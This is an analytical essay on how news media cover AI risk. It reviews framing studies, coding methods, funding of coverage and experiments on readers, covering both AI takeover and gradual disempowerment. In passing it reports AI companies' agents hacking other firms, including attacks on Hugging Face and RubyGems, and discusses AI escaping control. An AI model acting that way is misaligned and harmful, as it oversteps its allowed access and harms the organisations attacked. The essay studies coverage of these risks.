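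The date of the coverage probably explains more than the choice of outlets. Zai and colleagues included four tabloids, and their human coders still found mostly favourable frames in the two years before ChatGPT. The best evidence comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, because they compared different dates using the same outlets and method. Coverage did not necessarily turn negative overall. Vicsek and colleagues cite work that found more emphasis on risks after ChatGPT's launch, but also a preprint that found positive coverage still dominant.

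### How much coverage is about existential risk?

The clearest figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with more than 1.2 million links to English-language online articles that were published between January 2022 and October 2024 and contained at least one of 41 keywords. Removing unsuitable sites and pages they could not open left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported a negative impact of AI, summarise each impact in a sentence and assign each sentence to one category.

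Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported a negative impact, compared with 25.3% for economic risks, including job losses, and 1.86% for environmental risks. These percentages exclude articles that reported no negative impact. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles.

Even that figure may be slightly high. To test GPT-4o, two of the researchers categorised 1,060 impacts by hand and found 38 that concerned existential risk. The model identified nearly all of these but also applied the label to about a dozen others. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout, the true number of existential impacts would be about 1,300, not the 1,647 it found. The model's instructions, printed in the appendix, also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, a definition that belongs to the ethics category. The model presumably relied on the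 category's name instead, because it still did well on the test.

The share varied by region. It was 9.0% in Europe, 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Outlets on the political right gave the subject more attention than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%). The figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand was 23.1%, but the researchers say their sample contained few such articles, so it deserves little weight. Three articles out of 13, for example, would produce that percentage.

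Allaham and colleagues saw little sign that the news media had given in to doomsday rhetoric, and their evidence supports this for the period they studied. But none of these studies includes articles published after October 2024, so they all miss the reception of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the reports on the Kulveit paper and the wave of extinction coverage in September 2026. The 7% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of existential risk's share of today's news.

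### The same category, different stories

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, analysed 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It sorted the impacts into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Because the articles come from the same database and months as the 27-country sample, agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

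Coverage emphasized different risks in different countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in about 45% of the South African articles but 25% of the Israeli ones. In Britain and Australia, the most common category was malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation.

The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 36.7% of articles from left-wing outlets and 25.7% of those from right-wing outlets. But discrimination and toxic content appeared more often in right-wing outlets, in 36.1% of articles compared with 24.9% in left-wing outlets.

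The examples explain that result. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured leftists. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman after facial recognition flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Both kinds of article count as coverage of discrimination, but the victims differ. Under Entman's account, the articles define different problems and would probably suggest different remedies.

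Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed within the category of AI safety and system failures. Left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with safeguards that are easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that could wipe out humanity or escape human control. This is consistent with the 27-country study, which found a higher share of existential risk on the right. Vicsek and colleagues, however, cite research that found left-leaning outlets more critical of AI. Both findings could be true if the left worries more about bias and working conditions, and the right about extinction and censorship.

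The left-wing and right-wing outlets also differ in what they usually cover, which makes them harder to compare. More than a third of the left-wing articles came from Mashable, a site about technology and culture. About three quarters of the right-wing ones came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, which mainly cover politics and the media. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from comparing technology journalism with political commentary.

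### Where the gradual view disappears

None of the four classification schemes in the table separates a decisive catastrophe from a gradual one.

| Study | Existential risk | Takeover | Loss of human agency | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 7.24% of articles that report harm | Counts as existential risk | Mostly "over-reliance", part of cognitive risks (14.2%) | Part of economic risks (25.3%) |
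| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | No separate category | Part of AI safety, failures and limitations (14% to 21%, depending on the country) | Part of human-computer interaction (9.3%) | Part of socioeconomic and environmental harms (25% to 45%) |
| Vicsek and colleagues | "A few" of 208 articles | Closest category is "unforeseen risk, or run-away train" (9%) | No separate result | Massive job losses in 5 articles |
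| Zai and colleagues | Part of a "boon and bane" frame | Part of the same frame | No separate category | Part of the economic consequences frame |

Zai and colleagues' "boon and bane" frame covers portrayals of AI both as a gateway to heaven and as the end of humanity. They combine the two because both exaggerate the technology. They also record whether each instance is for or against AI, but the frame's total includes both utopian and doomsday predictions.

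The 27-country scheme could count an article entirely about the existential danger in the gradual view only under ordinary risks. For CBS News' story about Hammer Co., it would probably record one impact about lost jobs, which counts as an economic risk, and another about fading skills, which counts as over-reliance. It might well record nothing under existential risk, which the researchers define as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. That definition doesn't cover people permanently losing control of a prosperous society.

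The same scheme does have a category for concentration of power, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions. Allaham and colleagues left this category out of their main results because GPT-4o recognised only 27% of the cases that people identified.

The six-country scheme has a subcategory for loss of human agency, which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, but Allaham and colleagues report only the seven main categories. Their figure of 9.3% therefore combines loss of agency with unhealthy attachment to chatbots and doctors who trust software too readily. AI takeover shares its category with opaque algorithms and programs that don't work well, so a high total there might reflect fear of takeover or reports of chatbots making mistakes.

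These schemes suit their intended purposes, such as helping regulators see which harms worry the public. But they can't show whether the press neglects gradual disempowerment, because they split it across several categories and never recombine it.

### Why a mention is not a frame

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 articles about AI present a takeover as a main problem. A software search finds at least one of the words "extinction", "existential" and "takeover" in 120 of them, or 12%. (These numbers are invented.)

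Two coders then read all 1,000 articles independently and mark those that have the takeover frame. Both mark the same 30 articles and reject the same 950. Coder A also marks 15 that Coder B rejects, and B marks 5 that A rejects. They agree on 980 articles, or 98%.

That sounds excellent, but the frame is so rare that two careless coders who nearly always answered "no" would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Coder A marks 4.5% of the articles and B marks 3.5%. If they did so at random, both would say yes to 0.16% of the articles (0.045 × 0.035) and both would say no to 92.16% (0.955 × 0.965), so they would agree on about 92.3% by luck. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

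κ = (0.980 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.74 is respectable but much less impressive than 98% agreement. The coders discuss the 20 disputed articles and decide that 40 articles in total have the frame.

| | Takeover frame | No takeover frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search word present** | 32 | 88 | 120 |
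| **Search word absent** | 8 | 872 | 880 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The word search gives a figure three times too high. Of the 88 false hits, 25 concern company takeovers or an "existential" threat to a business. Another 43 mention extinction in passing, perhaps in a line about Hinton's career, and 20 bring it up only to dismiss it. The search also misses 8 articles that use none of the search terms but describe machines nobody can switch off.

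Searches in real studies also return many articles with little or no discussion of AI. Zai and colleagues searched for "artificial intelligence" in English and German and found 2,594 articles, but the coders identified a frame in only 1,588. The rest included event listings and articles that mentioned companies working in AI. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,525 of the 15,539 articles they retrieved because the text never mentioned AI.

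Zai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for their frames, but they used a different version that assumes random guesses would be spread evenly across the categories. In the invented example, chance agreement under that version would be 50% and kappa would be 0.96. A reader can't tell which of two studies had the more consistent coders without checking that both used the same formula.

Keyword searches would work even less well for the gradual view. A search for "gradual disempowerment" would miss articles that describe the process in other terms, while a search for "job losses" would find many that have nothing to do with losing control. To count articles that use this frame, coders would have to decide whether each one describes sudden or gradual change, and whether it suggests that people could still reverse it.

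## Why does the coverage take this shape?

Content analysis can show how often a subject appears in the news, but not why editors chose it. Journalists and their critics have proposed several reasons why takeover received so much coverage in September 2026 and gradual disempowerment almost none. Some concern reporting routines, others money or motive, and more than one could be true.

### The need for an event

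Editors usually want a news peg, a dated event that justifies running a story now. Coxon's resignation and the July break-in were both pegs, but a slow loss of influence doesn't happen on any particular day. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, describes the effect on AI reporting in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Companies keep releasing new models and products, and reporters cover each one. They seldom go back to ask whether people adopted a product or what the trade-offs were, because the answers take time and by then there is something newer to write about. Reporters would need to ask much the same questions to notice people gradually losing control.

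The rise and fall of extinction coverage fits this explanation. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that people had moved on from the subject and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. OpenAI then disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, after which Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own agents had hacked other companies. OpenAI later confirmed an attack on RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares these hacks to cockroaches, because one sighting usually means more to come. Each disclosure gave editors a new reason to cover extinction again, although the argument that AI could cause it had not changed since March.

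But a news peg does not guarantee attention. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, none of which brought such a quick response from politicians of both parties. One was a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who were far more senior than Coxon.

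Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more willing to listen because it had turned against the industry's data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and something as trivial as the timing of an algorithm may start it. Reporters can add to a cascade too. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow that journalists swarm around a subject when everyone on their social media feeds seems to be discussing it. These explanations are plausible, but Lichtenberg's came two days after the post had spread, and an editor in August could not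 have used them to predict which resignation would attract the most attention.

Repetition also weakens a news peg. Forlini began her September commentary by sighing at yet another doomsday post. By December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) was complaining in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* that the people who issue warnings never name a project or company that somebody could shut down. The technology companies raising the alarm that week did make a specific request, though, urging everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

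The lack of a news peg only partly explains how the gradual view is covered. Reporters have plenty of occasions to write about the early steps, since governments regularly publish employment figures, and Allaham and colleagues found far more coverage of economic risks than of existential ones. But reporters have no regular figures for the later steps. Boudreaux wants to track one such figure, the rate at which officials override AI.

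### Lessons from climate coverage

Climate reporters have dealt with a slow danger for decades. Akshat Rathi, who covers climate for Bloomberg, drew the comparison at a conference described in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). He said that his newsroom's coverage had improved once the climate desk began to collaborate with other desks. The same change might help with gradual disempowerment, because different reporters cover different parts of it. A labour correspondent covers job losses, a political correspondent covers ministers' reliance on software, and a technology correspondent covers product launches. Unless they work together, nobody is responsible for reporting how these developments are connected.

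Climate coverage is also the standard example of false balance, in which a reporter gives a minority claim the same weight as a well-supported one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Each of these balanced articles may have looked fair, but together they made the science seem much less settled than it was.

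AI reporters are harder to accuse of false balance, because researchers have no comparable agreement to misrepresent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Yet in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control AI. Both could be right, since a danger can be serious without being imminent. A reporter who quoted only one would mislead readers about what experts think.

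Some critics think AI coverage was too one-sided. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), published by the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters, accuses two American networks of echoing "hysterical fears" and praises a third for letting viewers decide for themselves. But letting viewers decide can also go wrong if they hear only from the extremes. Katharina Schell, deputy editor-in-chief of the Austrian news agency APA, found the tone of coverage in her region "either euphoric or scared", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025). In September 2026, Brooke Gladstone of the radio programme On the Media interviewed the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman about narratives that exaggerate or minimise AI's power. Both kinds risk misunderstanding the technology, according to WNYC's summary of the conversation, *How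 Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Equal time for a "doomer" and a "booster" would still leave out the gradual view, as AFP's guide did.

### Who counts as an expert

When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter responded only with stunned exclamations. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* uses the exchange to argue that journalists have barely questioned such claims because they assume the technology's makers know best. It cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how this news cycle decided who was an expert, and adds that programmes either ignored critics or cast them only as sceptics.

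Reporters depend on AI companies partly because the companies have the information. At the 2026 conference, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism said that so little is public that she has to work hard to cultivate sources. She has had some success with the lowest-paid workers, such as data labelers, who may be more willing to talk than their better-paid colleagues. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center described much coverage as "big tech narratives" that make AI seem so frightening and complicated that people stop asking how it works. Rathi was worried by how many reports cite no expert, according to the Reuters Institute.

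The subject is also hard. In *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI* (Inskeep, 2026), the broadcaster Steve Inskeep admitted that he finds it extraordinarily difficult to understand AI and then explain it to listeners. His guest, the technology journalist Kevin Roose, was struck that the people with the most exposure to AI seem to be the most afraid of it. A reporter who can't judge an argument has to judge the person making it, and a job at Anthropic looks like a good credential. This may be one reason the coverage didn't give Linehan enough answers.

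People who work in the AI industry see models before anyone else, so Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is too sweeping in holding that working there makes them less reliable as commentators. But their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already believe superintelligence is near have more reason to apply for a job at a company trying to build it. If enough people join for that reason, a staff survey would show widespread fear even if nothing they saw at work had caused it.

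Dependence on insiders doesn't explain why the coverage was so alarming, however. Before ChatGPT, Vicsek and colleagues found that articles quoting only people with a stake in a product were far more favourable than the rest, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have wanted a headline accusing it of gambling with people's lives. The choice of sources better explains whose future the story is about, since the clerks and junior analysts in the gradual view have no press office and don't announce their resignations to millions of people. Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, argues that news outlets said Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI would shape the future but never covered whose futures were at stake.

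### Do companies gain from fear?

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks the industry persuaded the press to panic. He says talk of doom benefits AI companies by making their software sound more capable than it is, preparing the public for laws that shield these companies from competition, distancing executives from their own decisions, and drawing attention away from less fantastical problems. Others make parts of the same argument. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, thinks apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's need for investment. Bonilla, writing from the political right, accuses the media of campaigning for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

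One document supports the link with investment. The Los Angeles Times says that Reuters and the Financial Times reported in late September on a leaked copy of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic could have had several motives for including the warning. *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』* (yomoyomo, 2026), a column on the Japanese site WirelessWire, quotes the commentator Masayuki Hatta's explanation that companies describe risks in a prospectus to inform investors and to protect themselves in future lawsuits. Hatta concludes that the passage doesn't prove Anthropic takes safety seriously. His reasoning also implies that the passage isn't proof of advertising.

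Bode weakens his case by describing Coxon's fear as a belief that software has become sentient. Coxon warned about AI clever enough to overpower people, which doesn't require it to be conscious. Bode is more persuasive about responsibility. The same Japanese column quotes Timnit Gebru's comparison with a bridge, in which investigators of a collapse ask who built the bridge so badly, not why it decided to fall. Reporters who write that a model "went rogue" can similarly overlook the responsibility of the people who built it, whether or not the company's warnings were sincere. But most of the six September reports compared earlier did assign companies some blame, because they traced the danger to competition between them.

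The belief that AI could destroy humanity is also older than the products it supposedly advertises. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. Hinton left Google to warn about the risk, and Bengio and Ord, who share the worry, are academics. This is good evidence that nobody invented the fear to sell chatbots, though a company can still profit from it. In 2023, New Lines Magazine noted that predicting an apocalypse kept Musk and the disgraced cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried in the news, but acknowledged that they might believe it. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the predictions might be a marketing strategy "at least in part".

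If the warnings are a marketing strategy, they have had awkward results for the companies. OpenAI put off its share sale until 2027 after Sam Altman cited safety concerns, according to The Irish Times' *'A lot of 'em can't even spell AI'* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would force AI companies to have outsiders evaluate their models and let the commerce department suspend any that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill that Sanders and Casar proposed would ban superintelligence outright. A ban would not benefit any company trying to build it, although critics can answer that large companies would cope with other new rules better than small ones.

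The companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic backs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for it. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman has supported Leading the Future, a political spending group whose opposition helped to weaken safety laws in California and New York. Groups like it now accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Daniel Kokotajlo told the newspaper that safety advocates are not trying to help the AI companies, but he conceded that many of them risk being too close to the companies to propose measures that would really hurt them.

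### Who pays for the coverage?

People who worry about AI have funded some of the coverage. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell Center, which funded the reporter behind CBS News' article on gradual disempowerment. Tarbell pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and up to $20,000. It also places fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and NBC News for up to two years. Much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so a major funder of AI journalism has had a financial interest in a company its journalists cover.

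Tarbell responds by pointing to its rules on editorial independence, which The Dossier also describes. Donors have no involvement in the journalism. A panel of independent judges scores the applications, Tarbell staff do not see stories before publication, and every funded article discloses the grant. In *The Case for Journalism on AI*, written early in 2025, a Tarbell staff member argues in a personal capacity that journalism differs from advocacy because it starts from questions, and estimates that only about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full time. The post's examples of good work include investigations of secrecy agreements at OpenAI and of a platform that generated sexual images of children, neither of which depends on the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

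The Dossier replies that choosing which proposals to fund is itself editorial power, and notes that Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree. This is its best argument, because the rules protect an article from interference after Tarbell has chosen it but can't make the choice neutral. In the post, the staff member also criticises outlets that treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype, which suggests a leaning. When a reader objected that scepticism is a legitimate position, the staff member called this "really fair pushback".

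The Dossier goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that the grants are an operation to spread panic. It doesn't identify any story that a donor changed, or compare funded articles with others from the same newsrooms. CBS News' article wasn't tied to a recent event and covered a danger that most outlets had ignored, so the money probably helped to get the subject into the news. But the article was a patient account of a hammer company. If grants like this affect the balance between the two views, they may help the gradual view more, because reporters will cover a resignation without a grant.

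ControlAI, a British non-profit, buys attention more directly by paying video creators to cover the danger of superintelligence. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public knows far too little about the risk and gets much of its information from creators. The paid videos reach far more people than ControlAI's own YouTube channel, whose videos in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. SciShow's Hank Green said he wants to show viewers a range of opinions and has also interviewed critics of AI companies' hype without sponsorship. He leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us".

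Green's statement suggests that a sponsor doesn't have to change a creator's mind. Still, an advertiser's payment differs from a journalist's grant, and the newspaper's report describes no rule about who has the final say over a sponsored script. Another programme, an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. That topic includes workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly makes videos about work and jobs.

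Critics see a campaign behind the coverage. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, though he has recently started a political spending group of his own. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, complains that money on both sides has polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights. News companies take money from the industry too. The Washington Post article that quotes Sacks and Hickok discloses that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Many publishers have signed such deals, usually on confidential terms, according to the Reuters Institute's account of its 2025 conference.

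Alarming stories also attract readers, and readers bring in money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who is very critical of AI safety campaigners, collected examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told her that he was not surprised. He also gave a more respectable reason for favoring alarming stories, which is that part of a journalist's job is to hold people to account, and congratulating a company doesn't do that.

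The gradual view takes longer to explain than the catastrophic one, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, argues that competition rewards stories that are cheap to produce. An appetite for bad news can't by itself explain why coverage neglects gradual disempowerment, because losing one's job and influence is also bad news.

Much of this argument is about motives, which the public record rarely settles.

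| | On the record | What critics infer | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI companies** | Anthropic warned of existential risk while preparing to sell shares | The warning was an advertisement, or a bid for rules that hurt rivals | Internal messages about why executives gave the warning |
| **Tarbell Center** | It pays reporters, and its judges and staff choose which ones | It pays for alarm | A comparison of funded and unfunded articles from the same newsrooms |
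| **ControlAI** | It pays creators to make videos about its cause | Creators repeat what the sponsor wants | Contracts showing who approves the script |
| **News outlets** | Some alarming stories drew unusually large audiences | Editors chase clicks and avoid challenging the powerful | Records of which stories editors turned down, and why |

### Ready-made stories

Science fiction taught people to picture hostile machines long before reporters had AI to cover. Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that everyone has grown up watching AI take over the world and has learned to expect it. In an episode of On the Media (WNYC, 2023), Gladstone similarly said that malevolent robots in fiction had influenced how people felt about AI. She compared much of that year's coverage to an old joke in which the only question is whether something is a threat or a menace.

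None of the six September reports mentions a film, so fiction's influence is hard to find in the articles themselves. It may reach the news through the people reporters quote. In Hedges's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore traces the early views of Silicon Valley's leaders partly to science fiction and comic books. The economist Max Kasy told the Reuters Institute's 2026 conference that Hollywood and technology executives both love a contest between men and machines, but that the real question is who controls the machines.

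However, fiction can't explain the timing. *The Terminator* was as famous in March 2026, when people had stopped talking about extinction, as it was in September. Fiction also offers more than killer robots. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in comfort and depend on a machine that nobody fully understands any more. The story would make a fair introduction to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, but it has no villain and far fewer people know it than know *The Terminator*.

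TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* argues that the scarier the name, the less anyone checks the reasoning behind it. It recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler spent two paragraphs on tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume all life, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". By 2004 he wished he had never coined the term. Gradual disempowerment has no monster or nickname, which may have limited both how much it is exaggerated and how much attention it gets.

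The column accepts that this time is different in that the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews similar history and finds far more predicted apocalypses than real ones, but says each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. A list of failed doomsdays is also biased, because people can compile one only if every prediction of their own extinction has so far been wrong.

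## Does the framing change what readers believe?

Karl Bode thinks talk of doom benefits AI companies partly because it draws attention away from ordinary problems. Other columnists put forward this distraction hypothesis in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, but she is suspicious of the timing, because they called for a slowdown just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

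Philip Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but wants urgent laws against existing dangers such as fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who argues that existential warnings may hide real dangers even if nobody intends it. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times lists environmental damage and job losses among the overlooked harms. His gravest example is the American bombing of a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which he says killed as many as 180 people after the military relied on AI to identify the target. He also suggests that Anthropic's warning might distract investors from its finances, since its leaked prospectus reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion.

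The editors of *Nature* were already making this complaint in 2023, when they urged people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, existential risk had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

The critics make three claims about warnings of extinction. The warnings might make readers worry less about bias or job losses, take up airtime and parliamentary time that would otherwise go to those problems, or give executives an excuse not to deal with them. Lennard's point is closest to the third claim. An experiment on readers can test only the first.

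### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested whether framing changes what readers believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

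Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (could be chance) |
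| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of present harms also rose slightly, which suggests that the headlines didn't distract people from those harms.

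The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually accept a result if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, but with 69 tests, about three would pass by luck even if no effect was real. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold. No similar fall appeared in Study 3, which was larger. A difference between countries could explain this, since half of the people in Study 2 were British, but chance is a simpler explanation. Judging by its statistics, Study 3 could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, but probably not a much bigger one.

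Participants in Study 3 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally serious if they happened. Rating human extinction about as serious as biased software is odd, so the scale may have measured severity poorly.

The main limitation of these experiments is that participants saw five headlines once, in a survey. In September 2026, people encountered the same warning for weeks on television, on their phones and in conversation. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or it could make people stop paying attention. The control group had also been exposed to the 2023 coverage of extinction risk, so comparing it with the other groups shows only the effect of five more headlines.

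Another drawback of ratings is that participants don't have to choose between risks. They can give extinction and job losses nine out of ten each, but a newspaper has only one lead story. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers dismiss present harms, but they don't show whether such headlines displace those harms from the front page or the parliamentary timetable. The title of the paper is therefore too broad. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

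### Which messages would people act on?

People can become more worried about AI without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead people to act. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want public pressure for laws to reduce the risk. But they argue that talking about extinction is unlikely to create that pressure, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover. They would start from worries people already have, hoping that concern about present harms can win support for action on future ones. The distraction hypothesis, by contrast, holds that attention to future risks draws attention away from present harms.

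An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best and messages about children came second, ahead of weapons of mass destruction, mental health and inequality. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

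Trippenbach and colleagues present their test as a measure of what would mobilise people, for example to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only chose between sentences. Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that these choices predict political action. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Matt Shumer's advice on personal preparation would suit people who think this way, but it wouldn't mobilise them politically.

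The method also produces only relative scores, so the message that comes last could still be persuasive. Three sentences are a small sample of what a campaign might say about a theme. One message about a chatbot therapist scored so low that it lowered the average for mental health, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same to the average for that theme.

The test took place 11 months before Coxon resigned. At that time, Trippenbach and colleagues could point out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement and that few people searched online for "AI extinction". That argument is weaker now that politicians have responded to one such warning within about two days, although their response doesn't amount to a mass movement.

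None of the six themes was a gradual loss of control. The strong result for jobs suggests that people would listen to the first part of the gradual view, but it doesn't show whether they would care about the later part, in which they permanently lose their influence.

### An evening at Harvard

News reports seldom give the full argument that AI could take over, but a public talk can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at one such talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument in his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes before the audience had its turn. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment,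 assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the effect because attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value. The median therefore jumps by 20 points when the middle-ranked answer moves up one range. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

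The effect was strongest among people who were new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but it makes sense that an argument moves people more the first time they hear it.

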